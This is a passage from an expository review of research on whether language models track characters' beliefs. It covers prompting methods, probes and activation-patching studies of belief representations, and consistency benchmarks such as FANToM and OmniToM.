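The second prompt turns a question about belief into a question about a plain story. On false-belief questions from ToMi, GPT-4 scored 25.5% when it answered directly, 74% when it reasoned step by step, and 88% with SimToM. GPT-3.5's score fell from 67% to 34% with step-by-step reasoning but rose to 81% with SimToM. On BigToM, which has more natural stories, GPT-4 already scored 89% and gained little.

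Wilf and colleagues also put both steps into a single prompt for GPT-3.5, which worked much less well. The instructions were nearly the same, but the full story was still in the prompt when the model answered. This fits the fourth view, because the model could filter the story but didn't stick to the filtered version when the rest was available.

Another of their results is evidence against this view. Models nearly solved both benchmarks when people did the filtering. Many of the errors that remained under SimToM therefore came from models wrongly inferring what the character knew when they did the filtering themselves.

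### Handing the record to a program

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents SymbolicToM, a system that leaves less of the work to the model. It keeps a graph of the true state of the story, with people, objects and places as points and relations such as "is in" as links. It keeps similar graphs of what each character believes and of what each character thinks every other character believes.

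Suppose Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves the room, and Bob moves it to a box. When the system reads the sentence about Bob, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model states the result, "the celery is in the box", and the system adds this link to the true graph.
2. The system finds the witnesses, who are all the characters connected to the new link. Bob is in the room with the box, and Alice isn't.
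3. It removes links that the sentence contradicts, such as the celery being in the basket.
4. It makes the same changes in the graphs that involve only witnesses. Bob's own graph changes, but Alice's doesn't, and neither does the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes.

To answer "Where does Bob think Alice will look for the celery?", the system selects that last graph, retrieves the corresponding sentences, and prompts a language model with the simpler question of where the celery is. With this method, GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi rose by 38 points to 92%.

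For the four colleagues in the launch story, two levels of nesting would take 4² = 16 graphs, one for each entry in the table of beliefs. Ana's news has two witnesses, Ana and Chloe, so it would update 2² = 4 of the graphs, the right number. The next step is riskier because the system assumes that someone who enters a room learns everything the true graph records about it. That works for celery in plain sight, but applied literally, it could record Ben as knowing the new date as soon as he came back from his call.

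SymbolicToM provides little evidence on whether models infer beliefs but fail to use them, because a program works out who believes what and selects which graph to consult. The model only has to understand single sentences and answer simple questions about a few of them.

### Stating what a character doesn't know

In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) object that hiding events avoids the hard part. They compare it to the Stroop test, in which people see the word "blue" printed in red ink and have to name the ink's colour. The test measures whether they can resist the urge to read the word. Someone who first rewrote the word as "red" would get the answer right without resisting that urge. Similarly, a model that no longer sees the oat milk doesn't have to resist mentioning it.

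Their alternative leaves the story intact and has the model say what the character missed. They first tried this by hand, inserting "Liam does not know that" before every event that Liam hadn't perceived. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose substantially, and questions about true beliefs didn't suffer. PICTURE then has the model produce these statements itself:

1. The model works out what the character does and doesn't know, and reasons step by step in its own words to an answer.
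2. A further prompt has it extract the final answer from that reasoning.

In one example, Liam is in the front yard with a radish in a crate. He leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. With SimToM, GPT-3.5 cut the story down to Liam entering and leaving, which removed both the crate and the bottle, and it then answered incorrectly. With PICTURE, it went through the events one at a time, wrote that Liam didn't know about the move, and answered "crate".

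Jeon and Lee checked GPT-3.5's reasoning on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. With SimToM, the model treated events the character had missed as known in 18% of the questions and dropped events the character knew about in 30%. With PICTURE, the rates were 2% and 6%. The more common error with SimToM was therefore to leave out what the character knew, which the curse of knowledge can't explain. Jeon and Lee blame the strict output format, because a model that has to return a cut-down story makes mistakes it wouldn't make in free text.

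The difference was largest in longer conversations. On false-belief questions from FANToM, GPT-4o scored 52.5% when it answered directly, 79.6% with SimToM and 91.5% with PICTURE. GPT-3.5 still did worse with SimToM than with PICTURE when step-by-step reasoning was added to SimToM, so the extra reasoning alone doesn't explain PICTURE's advantage.

Keeping the story intact also matters outside tests. A model playing Chloe can't discard the real date, Friday, to predict what Ben will do, because it needs that date to decide whether to correct him.

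PICTURE's failures, however, count against the fourth view. Of 50 wrong answers that GPT-3.5 still gave on ToMi, 80% contained a mistaken account of what the character knew, often because the model had confused the order in which people left and objects moved. Once a prompt makes the model state what a character knows before it answers, most of the remaining errors come from inferring that knowledge incorrectly.

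### Training a model to write the record

Every prompt has to include a request for the record. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained a model to write out the current state, including who believes what, by default. They argue that step-by-step reasoning works when each step depends only on a short stretch of recent text. Writing out the state makes this possible because the model can continue from the latest state without going back over the whole story.

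Versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B were trained on ExploreToM-style stories, each with 20 actions, and tested on new stories. One version restated every action, then wrote out the characters' relevant beliefs, and answered 86.6% of questions correctly. A second restated only the sentences that bore on the answer and scored 69.4%. A third restated every action and described what had just changed and who was present, but never wrote out a belief. It scored lowest, at 43.8%, although its reasoning was nearly as long as the first version's.

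That last result is informative because a list of who was present at each step contains much of what one needs to work out the beliefs. You et al. found something similar with far larger models, which mostly recorded access correctly but made mistakes when combining the facts. In both cases the weak point is the step from identifying who witnessed what to inferring what each person believes, which is earlier than the fourth view would place it.

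When the model wrote out beliefs less often, its accuracy fell steadily, until it did no better than a model trained to answer without reasoning. But writing records too often can also lower accuracy, though Nadgir and colleagues measured this on equations, not stories. They trained other versions of the model to solve for *x* and, during the test, replaced 30% of the model's steps with random ones that a careful solver could undo. A version that wrote out the equation after every step got 190 answers right, compared with 428 for a version that never wrote it out. Models that wrote out states frequently tended to carry an error in one state into the next. Similarly, if a belief record once wrongly lists Ben as present for Ana's news, every later entry about him may repeat the mistake.

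### What would decide between the hypotheses

If help raises a model's score, the unaided score understated what the model could do. Saxena and colleagues are careful to claim no more than this. The help may have supplied the step the model was missing, and if the model still fails with help, the researchers may only have chosen the wrong kind.

Two controls would make the effect of the reminders easier to interpret. Researchers could remind a model of its answer to some other question about the story, to see how much of the gain comes from any extra prompt. They could also add versions of each story in which the character does find out, for example because a shop assistant warns Mary about the mould. A model that uses its inference about what Mary knows should then change all three answers, while one that has merely learned to favour the unaware option would not. The current SimpleToM stories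 can't be used to distinguish between these two kinds of model.

Giving models a correct record of who knows what, as in the DynToM experiment, tests whether they can use that information without also requiring them to infer it. If the strongest models still made bad predictions from a complete and correct record, that would be evidence that they lack the ability to use it. If they predicted well, the remaining question would be why they don't produce or consult such a record unprompted. Neither Gu's study nor Yang's included newer models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which You and colleagues tested on nested beliefs, so the gap between inferring what others know and using it may be smaller now.

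"Unused competence" also covers two situations. When a model predicts that Mary will report the mould, it may have inferred that she is unaware of it but not used this in its prediction. Or it may not have inferred what she knows, and would do so only if asked. Both would produce the same wrong answer, and a reminder would fix both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the network internally represents Mary's ignorance while it answers the behaviour question.

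## Whether models keep a separate internal record for each character

Looking inside the network can also help decide between the first two views. If models track what characters believe, researchers should be able to find and change a representation of Ben's belief about Wednesday, whereas models that rely on surface cues may have no such representation.

### Reading activations and changing them

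A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists one layer at a time. The numbers are called *activations*, and they depend on the input text, unlike the model's parameters, which are the same for every text. Each layer contains *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

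A *linear probe* checks whether the activations contain a given piece of information. Researchers run the model on many stories, record the activations at one point in the network, and note for each story whether, say, a character is wrong about where the cat is. They then fit a weighted sum of the recorded numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Researchers choose the weights so that the score is positive when the character is wrong and negative when the character is right. If the score also sorts new stories correctly, the information is in the activations.

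A probe can recover information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. A complex probe may also compute the information itself instead of reading it from the activations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model that researchers trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A probe recovered the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, but the probe was complex enough that it could have worked them out from the moves. Later work showed that a linear probe was enough if it classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Researchers also edited the activations to flip a piece, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This showed that the model uses the positions, which a probe alone can't show.

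Changing activations in this way is an *intervention*. Researchers can set a component's output to zero, add a chosen pattern to the activations (steering), or replace activations with ones recorded from a different text (patching). If the model's answers change as a hypothesis predicts, that is evidence that the model uses what the researchers changed.

Interventions need controls too, because almost any large disturbance changes some answers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tried to steer a model from an object's real colour to its colour in a painting. Their pattern changed 48% of the answers, which is within the range of 16% to 58% for 20 random patterns of the same size.

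### The protagonist and the all-seeing reader

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024) applied both methods to false-belief stories. According to van Duijn and colleagues, linear probes on the attention heads of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, could separately decode what the protagonist believed and what a reader who had seen everything would believe. Steering along the patterns the probes found changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the probes hadn't been trained on, so the models appeared to use the information.

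Bortoletto and colleagues, also in 2024, extended this to more models. They found more reliable representations of belief in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. When they reworded the prompt, the representation of the reader's perspective stayed fairly stable, but the representation of the character's perspective changed even when the rewording should have made no difference, contrary to what the favourable view predicted. This suggests that a curse of knowledge could arise in a model because its representation of the facts is more stable than its representation of what someone else believes.

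Zhu's result shows that models can represent a belief separately from the facts, but it doesn't show that they can distinguish several people's beliefs. It covers only two perspectives, those of a protagonist and an all-seeing reader. The launch story has four people and a reader, and Ben's and Dev's perspectives differ from each other as well as from the reader's.

### What Carla believes the cup contains

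The most detailed account of how a model does this comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). They wrote a set of simple stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what a character believes a container holds, such as what Carla believes is in the cup, or answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about it.

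The researchers found that Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, answers by a process they call a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the other half to its owner, who can later use it to get the coat back. In the model, the half on the coat is an "address", the owner's half is a "pointer", and the coat is the information to retrieve. For Carla and the cup, the steps are:

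1. **Ordering IDs.** The model marks each character, object and drink with its place in the order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
2. **Binding.** At the token "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup alongside coffee's own ID. It does the same with Bob and the bottle at "beer".
3. **Binding lookback.** The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their IDs reach the final token, where the model is about to answer. They match the IDs stored at "coffee", and the model retrieves coffee's ID, which amounts to "the second drink".
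4. **Answer lookback.** The model uses "the second drink" as a new pointer. It matches the token "coffee", and this time the model retrieves the word itself.

Attention heads do the matching. The amount of attention that a later token *t* pays to an earlier token *s* is proportional to

exp( **q***ₜ* · **k***ₛ* / √*d* )

where the head computes the list **q***ₜ* from the activations at the later token, which include the pointer, and **k***ₛ* from those at the earlier one, which include the address. The length of each list is *d*. When pointer and address match, the product of the two lists is large, and the head copies information mainly from that token.

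Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model would learn this because the story comes before the question. The model can't prepare every possible answer in advance, but it can label the facts and look them up later.

### Beer instead of coffee or tea

The best evidence for these steps is an experiment in which the model gives an answer that is wrong for both stories. In the second story, Carla fills the cup with tea first, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, but the right answer is now "tea". The researchers ran Llama on the original story but replaced its activations at the final token with those from the second story, one layer at a time.

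When they did this at any layer from 34 to 52, Llama output "beer". That answer makes sense only if the transplanted activations contained a pointer to the first drink, which is tea in the second story and beer in the original. Activations containing the word "tea" should have produced "tea", and activations containing nothing relevant should have left the answer as "coffee". After layer 56, the same swap made Llama output "tea", so the model had retrieved the word by then. The late swap produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories like this that the researchers ran.

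Similar swaps at other tokens located the earlier steps:

| Layers | Tokens | What the activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The IDs of the matching character and object, and the drink's own ID |
| 34–52 | Final token | The ID of the drink that answers the question |
| After 56 | Final token | The drink itself |

In other stories, two extra sentences state whether each character can observe the other's actions. If Bob can observe Carla, he should know about the coffee. Here the model adds a *visibility lookback*. It assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about Bob watching Carla and copies that ID to the question. Matching the two IDs brings information about Carla to the question, and the model can then treat Bob as knowing what she knows.

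To test this, the researchers took a story in which the right answer was "unknown" and swapped in activations from a story in which the character could see. Swapping them at the visibility sentence changed the answer up to layer 23, and swapping them at the question changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when the researchers made both swaps together. This would be expected if the model matches two copies of an ID in those layers, because changing only one copy leaves a mismatch. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but stories with two characters aren't enough to determine whether it does.

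This evidence suggests that Llama labels each fact with the people and things connected to it, and works out what Bob believes when a question depends on it, rather than keeping separate records for Bob and Carla. That can still be good tracking, since tracking beliefs doesn't require storing each one separately.

### Where the evidence for lookbacks runs out

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on CausalToM. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them, all trained to follow instructions.

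| | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 95 | 92 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 88 | 97 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 96 | 91 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 95 | 72 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 72 | 31 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 53 | 39 |

Only the first three scored above 80% in both conditions, and the researchers found the same mechanism in all three. They didn't look for it in the others. They also ran the swaps only on stories the model had answered correctly. This makes sense for studying how models reach right answers, but it leaves open what happens when a model gets such a story wrong. The lookback might fail, or the model might retrieve the right belief and then give a different answer.

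CausalToM also contains no false beliefs. Each container is filled once and its contents never change, so the right answer is always either what the container holds or "unknown". Llama has to recognise when Carla doesn't know the contents, but it never has to track a false belief of hers separately from the truth.

Prakash and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing Llama 3 70B on BigToM, a set of more natural stories that does include false beliefs. They found signs of the same lookbacks at similar layers, but they call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat all the experiments. The activation patterns that carried the information differed considerably between the two sets of stories, so Llama may follow the same procedure in both without having a single, reusable way of representing a belief.

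Researchers have also done little testing of the mechanism with more than two characters. When they added a third character, object and drink, the three best models still solved the task as long as nobody could see anyone else. None of them consistently solved the version with visibility sentences, which state who can see whom. The launch story has more than three people, and a reader has to infer from Ben's phone call who can see whom.

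The labels on "coffee" identify one character, one object and one drink, but a nested belief such as "Ana thinks Ben believes the launch is on Wednesday" involves two people in different roles. To track it, the model would need either another label or a chain of lookbacks. The study didn't test whether models have either.

### False beliefs, old photographs and Python

Suppose Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. To predict where she will look for it, a model has to choose the old location over the current one. It has to make the same choice to say where the truck appears in a photograph taken before the move, although a photograph has no mind. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tests whether models handle the two cases in the same way. It also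 tests a third case, from Python, in which a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, while a second name for the same list gives the new ones.

One study patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5 14B in turn and measured how much the answer changed. Some heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether a belief, photograph or copy had become outdated. Heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The heads that detected outdated beliefs were largely the same ones that detected outdated photographs and copies, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.90 across all the heads.

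The researchers then took the activation pattern that marked a photograph as outdated and added it while the model answered questions about beliefs. This shifted the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities by 23.2 points towards the other location, slightly more than the 20.9 points from the belief stories' own pattern. The Python pattern shifted them by 15.6 points. Transfer in the other directions was weaker, and on photographs the Python pattern had only 23% of the effect of the photographs' own pattern.

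These results count against the idea that the model is just recalling the Sally-Anne script, because a Python program doesn't resemble a story about someone leaving a room. They also don't show that the model has anything specialised for minds. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that their materials were regular enough for the model to have used a very abstract template. A defender of the favourable view could accept all this, since it matters little whether a method for tracking beliefs also works on photographs.

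Steele and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from sentences in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, in Alice's belief, yesterday or in a hypothetical situation. They trained a small adjustable part of the activations to control which colour three models with about 3 billion parameters gave for one kind of context, then used it unchanged on the others. They scored the transfer as

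index = (effect on other contexts − effect of a random pattern) / (effect on its own context − effect of a random pattern)

so that 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as on its own context. The three models scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. Belief was not a special case.

A signal that means "use the old value" is enough for Alice and the truck. In the launch story, the model must also connect that signal to the right person, because Ben still has the old date while Dev, who was also absent when the news came, has the new one. Sahin and colleagues used only one belief and two locations in each story, and they list stories with several people's beliefs, nested beliefs and repeated updates as future work.

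### Reporting a value and using it

Steele and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the fourth view, that models infer what others know but fail to use it. They gave a model the colour of an object and a rule that assigned blue or green objects to one person and red or brown objects to another. The model could either report the colour or say who should get the object. If it used a single record for both, changing that record should have changed both answers.

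In Qwen2.5 3B, changing the part of the activations that controlled the reported colour changed the report every time, but never changed who got the object. Changing a different part changed who got the object every time, and the reported colour 32% of the time. So the model could report one colour while acting on another. The two were less separate in Falcon3 3B, where changing the report also changed who got the object 49% of the time.

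If beliefs work the same way, this would explain how a model can say that Mary is unaware of the mould and still predict that she will report it. On the favourable view, by contrast, a model would use one pattern both to say what Ben thinks and to predict which evening he will work late. But the colour in this test was a plain fact, not a character's belief, and both models are small.

### Belief heads in Pythia

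Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report attention heads that seem to specialise in beliefs. Mechanist is an AI research agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, that designed and ran the experiments after people had set the topic. It told models, for example, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey, and then asked either where James thinks the final is or where it actually is.

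In Pythia-1B, an open research model with a billion parameters, setting one head in an early layer to zero cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%. Accuracy on the facts was still 71%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Setting three later heads to zero instead cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. Setting random heads to zero had little effect. Mechanist found comparable heads in other Pythia models and in the OLMo and Qwen2.5 families, although in larger models accuracy on the facts depended on more heads.

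Calling these "belief heads" may overstate what they do. In the questions about James, Los Angeles is the only location mentioned, so a model can answer by repeating it. In the questions about reality, it has to ignore Los Angeles and recall New Jersey. The early head may help copy from the prompt, and the later ones may help recalled facts override copied text. That would explain why accuracy on James's belief became perfect without them. A prompt in which James believes one thing and Mary another would be a better test, because the model couldn't determine whose belief to give by copying alone.

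The prompts also state what James believes, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what he saw or heard. Much stronger models still often get stated beliefs wrong. In a multiple-choice stress test, GPT-5.4 always got the facts right but reported the stated belief correctly only 49% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it correctly 55% of the time. Nobody outside the companies that make these models can check whether they have similar attention heads.

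### When one character's ignorance affects another

Pythia-1B was good at reporting stated beliefs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but inferring beliefs is much harder. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested saved versions of the Pythia and Olmo2 models from different points in training, using the 192 passages from Trott and colleagues' study of 41 models. Every Pythia model stayed at chance throughout training. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in training. Both model size and the amount of training text seem to matter, since Pythia had seen about a tenth as much text as Olmo2, and the smallest Olmo2 model didn't improve despite seeing plenty.

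In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves the wine to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The questions in the original test are about David. Rivière and colleagues added questions about Marta, who always knows where the wine is because she put it there.

Olmo2 13B, the best model on the original test, often misjudged Marta's belief, favouring "garage" after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". This was partly an effect of the verb "thinks", as in the earlier study. But the model also gave "garage" a higher probability when David had missed the move than when he had seen it, though this should have no bearing on what Marta knows. In the researchers' statistical model, David's ignorance multiplied the odds of "garage" over "fridge" by roughly two and a half.

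Here one character's ignorance affects the beliefs the model attributes to another, which the curse of knowledge can't explain. A model could easily make this mistake if it had a single signal for "somebody has missed something" and applied it to whichever person the question mentions, but it shouldn't if it kept a separate record for each character. The attention heads that Sahin and colleagues describe could produce such an error if nothing tied them to a particular person. This explanation is a guess, because Rivière and colleagues measured only the probabilities of answers and didn't look inside Olmo2.

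Olmo2 13B learned to say where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it learned to predict where David would look, as one would expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts. Its answers about who had moved the wine showed a further inconsistency. It could say that Marta had moved it to the fridge, but when asked who had first put it in the garage, it tended to name Marta again, even though David's belief about the wine depends on his having put it there. These results come from a version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions. That training improved some of its answers about David.

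### An experiment that would settle it

Models hold some internal information about characters' beliefs separately from the facts, and in small stories this information affects the models' answers, which a pure surface-cue account would not predict. This does not establish that models keep a separate record for each character, because no study has yet shown a model keeping three people's conflicting beliefs about the same fact apart and then changed one of those beliefs without disturbing the others.

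Researchers could run such a test on the launch story. They would write a second version in which Ben stays in the room and hears the news, and find the activations that differ between the two versions. They would then run the model on the original story, replacing those activations with the ones from the second version. If the model keeps track of who knows what, exactly five of the sixteen entries in the table of beliefs should change from Wednesday to Friday: Ben's own belief, what he thinks Ana and Chloe believe, and what each of them thinks he believes. The other eleven entries and the real launch date should stay the same.

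The test should also include an applied question. If Ben now expects a Friday launch, the model should predict that he will work late on Thursday instead of Tuesday. If the model's answer about his belief changes but this prediction doesn't, the model has separate representations for reporting a belief and for predicting behaviour from it, as Steele and colleagues found with colours. If the swap also changes the model's answers about Dev's view of Ana, the signal isn't specific to Ben. If no swap produces an orderly change, the right answers probably came from something other than a record of access.

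Researchers would need to keep the stories that the model gets wrong. Suppose it incorrectly outputs that Ben expects a Friday launch. If a probe finds a signal that he was out of the room, and strengthening that signal corrects the answer, the model had the information but failed to use it. If the signal is missing, the model didn't compute what Ben had missed. Researchers should also repeat the test with more people and deeper nesting, to see whether the ordering IDs become harder to distinguish before accuracy falls.

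All of these questions come from outside the story. Van Duijn and colleagues propose intervening on a model's representations of belief while it plays a game such as Hanabi, in which players see one another's cards but not their own and must act on what the others know. As far as they know, nobody has done this.

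## Whether tracking stays consistent across questions, belief changes and long texts

Researchers can't edit the activations of the strongest models, because the developers don't release the weights. But they can still look for a stable record by checking whether a model's answers are consistent. A model that keeps one record of the launch story should give matching answers to "When does Ben think the launch is?", "Does Ben know that the launch is on Friday?" and "Who knows that the launch is on Friday?" If Chloe later corrects Ben, the model should be able to report both his old belief and his new one. Its answers also shouldn't get worse just because the meeting transcript is fifty pages long.

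When a model answers a question about Ben's beliefs incorrectly, there are four likely causes. It may have lost a fact, such as the half-sentence about his phone call. It may have the facts but misjudge what Ben had access to, correctly reporting that he was out of the room but still answering as if he had heard Ana's news. It may update badly, either by saying Ben still believes Wednesday after Chloe has told him about Friday, or by overwriting the old belief so that it can't report what he thought that morning. Or the question may be ambiguous, and the model's answer may be as good as the one in the answer key. Only wrong access and bad updating count directly against a model's tracking of who knows what, but most benchmarks report a single score that doesn't separate the four causes.

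### One fact, six questions

The best-known test of consistency comes from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*. An OpenAI model wrote its 256 small-talk conversations, in which people come and go. In one of them, Kailey steps out for coffee while Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. The model under test reads the conversation and answers six types of question about who knows the breed:

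1. What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (in the model's own words)
2. The same question, with two answers to choose from.
3. List everyone who knows the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?"
4. Does this person know the correct answer? (yes or no, for each person)
5. List everyone who knows that Linda has a golden retriever.
6. Does this person know that? (yes or no, for each person)

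All six depend on who was there when Linda described the dog. The third and fourth are a little harder than the last two because the model has to infer the breed.

A model gets a point on the "All" score only if it answers every question about a fact correctly, except the free-form question, which the students in the human comparison didn't answer. The table shows results for the shorter version of the conversations. The yes-or-no rows are F1 scores, which are close to percentages correct here.

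| | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to think step by step | Flan-T5-XL, after training on FANToM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief, two options** | 73.3 | 80.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| **List who can answer** | 37.8 | 51.1 | 78.7 | 90.6 |
| **List who has the information** | 36.4 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 90.6 |
| **Yes or no: can this person answer?** | 85.9 | 88.5 | 86.7 | – |
| **Yes or no: does this person know?** | 90.3 | 92.1 | 86.2 | – |
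| **All** | 12.3 | 26.6 | 53.7 | 87.5 |

GPT-4 chose the right belief for the absent person 73% of the time, but it correctly listed who knew the information less than 40% of the time. A reader who can't say who knows the breed has no sound basis for saying what Kailey believes about it. Kim and colleagues call correct belief answers without that basis "illusory" theory of mind. Even for a single character, GPT-4's answers about whether the character could answer a question and whether they had the relevant information agreed only 67% of the time.

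The direction of the errors depended on the question format. When asked for a list, models more often included people who had missed the information than left out people who had heard it, so they mostly over-attributed knowledge. Yes-or-no questions produced relatively more under-attribution. Thinking step by step mainly reduced over-attribution, and in most models it increased under-attribution in lists. If a model drew all its answers from one record of who knows what, its mistakes about Kailey should go in the same direction in every format.

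The comparison with people is less even than the table suggests. Eleven students answered 32 sets of questions between them, so the true human score could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 95%. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which would have been redundant after the lists, but the models had to answer them for nearly four people per fact and in both versions. A model that gets 87% of such questions right would get four in a row right about 57% of the time, which is close to Flan-T5-XL's overall score. That score may therefore reflect the number of answers required as much as any inconsistency between them.

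### The same conversations in 2026

In a 2026 rerun on a sample of FANToM, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60 on the "All" metric. GPT-5.5 did best with 67.4, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for people.

That is a large improvement, but its exact size is uncertain. The rerun used 174 of the 870 question sets, and a small language model graded the answers in place of the original string-matching rules, which could mark a correct answer wrong. GPT-4's score more than doubled, to 26.6, when it reasoned step by step, so that is the fairer baseline if the newer models also reasoned before answering. Kim and colleagues' 2023 results also varied, with GPT-4 scoring 12.3 in June and the same version scoring 4.1 in October.

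A model can score 67 on "All" while making very few individual mistakes. If errors were independent, a model that answered 96% of questions correctly would get all ten questions in a set right about two-thirds of the time.

The new models' remaining errors were concentrated where GPT-4's had been. They did well when choosing between two beliefs and worse when listing everyone who knew something. One of the two patterns that stood out in their mistakes was crediting people with knowledge they didn't have. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude still counted Nathaniel among those who knew about the volunteering.

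The other pattern was excessive caution, which led models to leave people off lists. GPT-5.5 did this with a conversation in which Tatianna explains how she uses her own hardships to help others, and Jada praises her for it in front of Cash. GPT-5.5 apparently required an explicit statement before counting anyone as knowing the information, though hearing the exchange should have been enough. This resembles the "hyperconservatism" that Strachan and colleagues saw in GPT-4 on faux pas stories.

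Some of the official answers are also open to dispute. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives and says she's back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition, because she wasn't there. The model answered that he believes she does know it, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena. The mix-up probably comes from the prompt that Kim and colleagues used to generate the conversations, which described each new arrival as someone who "comes back after leaving". Crowd workers removed about 8.6% of the question sets as erroneous, but they evidently missed this one. If other sets have similar problems, a perfect reader would score below 100, and the answer key would account for some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and a perfect score.

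### Writing out the whole record

FANToM's questions still concern one fact at a time. In OmniToM, the benchmark that Bawatneh and colleagues built from 895 short stories, a model has to write the whole record. In the extraction stage, it lists the facts of the story, then what each character believes, then what the characters believe about each other's beliefs. GPT-5 compares this list with a reference list and decides which entries match. The score combines two fractions:

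P = matched entries in the model's list / all entries in the model's list

R = matched entries in the reference list / all entries in the reference list

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one story, Xiao Hong wants to move to a bigger office, which her colleague Xiao Li occupies. All six entries in a sample answer match something in the reference, so precision is 1. The answer misses one of the reference's six entries, that the two are colleagues, so recall is 5/6 and F1 is about 0.91. A model's precision falls if it records unsupported beliefs, as Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's models tended to do, and its recall falls if it records too little.

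In the labelling stage, the model gets the reference beliefs and assigns seven labels to each, such as whether it is true and how the character came to hold it. One label, "knowledge access", records whether the information is private to one character, shared by some, or public.

The best extraction score was 61.6 out of 100, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models recovered facts more reliably than beliefs. In the labelling stage, the best model got 86% of all labels right, but the ten models scored only 56% to 75% on knowledge access, with GPT-5 at 67%. Most models had particular trouble with information that some characters share, as Ana and Chloe share the Friday launch. Since the labelling stage supplies the beliefs, models can't fail there by omitting one. The low scores therefore suggest that models misjudge who has access to information more than they lose facts, although the line between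 "shared" and "public" may sometimes be subjective.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers, so the test partly measures agreement with Claude. On 21 stories that people had annotated by hand, Claude's labels were right 94% of the time, but its extraction score was only 72.9. A model can therefore lose points in the extraction stage for being right where Claude was wrong. Scores rose by 2 to 7 points when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced Claude's references with Mistral-Large's, and by 14 to 19 points when they replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge. The ranking of the models hardly changed either time. The figure of 61.6 therefore means little by itself, but the contrast between facts and beliefs should be more robust.

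OmniToM also shows that a model's written record of what characters know can be inconsistent with its answers. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models on extraction but last on ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same stories. This fits the fourth view, that models infer what characters know but fail to use it, though Gemma may simply handle multiple-choice questions badly. Conversely, some models answered every question about a story correctly despite having recorded a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent.

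### What someone used to believe

People's past beliefs explain their past actions. To understand why Ben ordered pizza for Tuesday evening before Chloe corrected him, a reader has to remember that he still expected a Wednesday launch at the time. A tracker that keeps only the latest version of each belief would lose the reason for the order.

In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested whether models remember what someone used to believe, using a benchmark called DToM-Track. Llama 3 70B wrote both sides of ten-turn conversations, following a plan that set when one speaker would change their mind. For example, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager explains that it needs 24 hours' notice. Six models then answered questions about what the customer believes now, what the customer believed before, and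 when the belief changed. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

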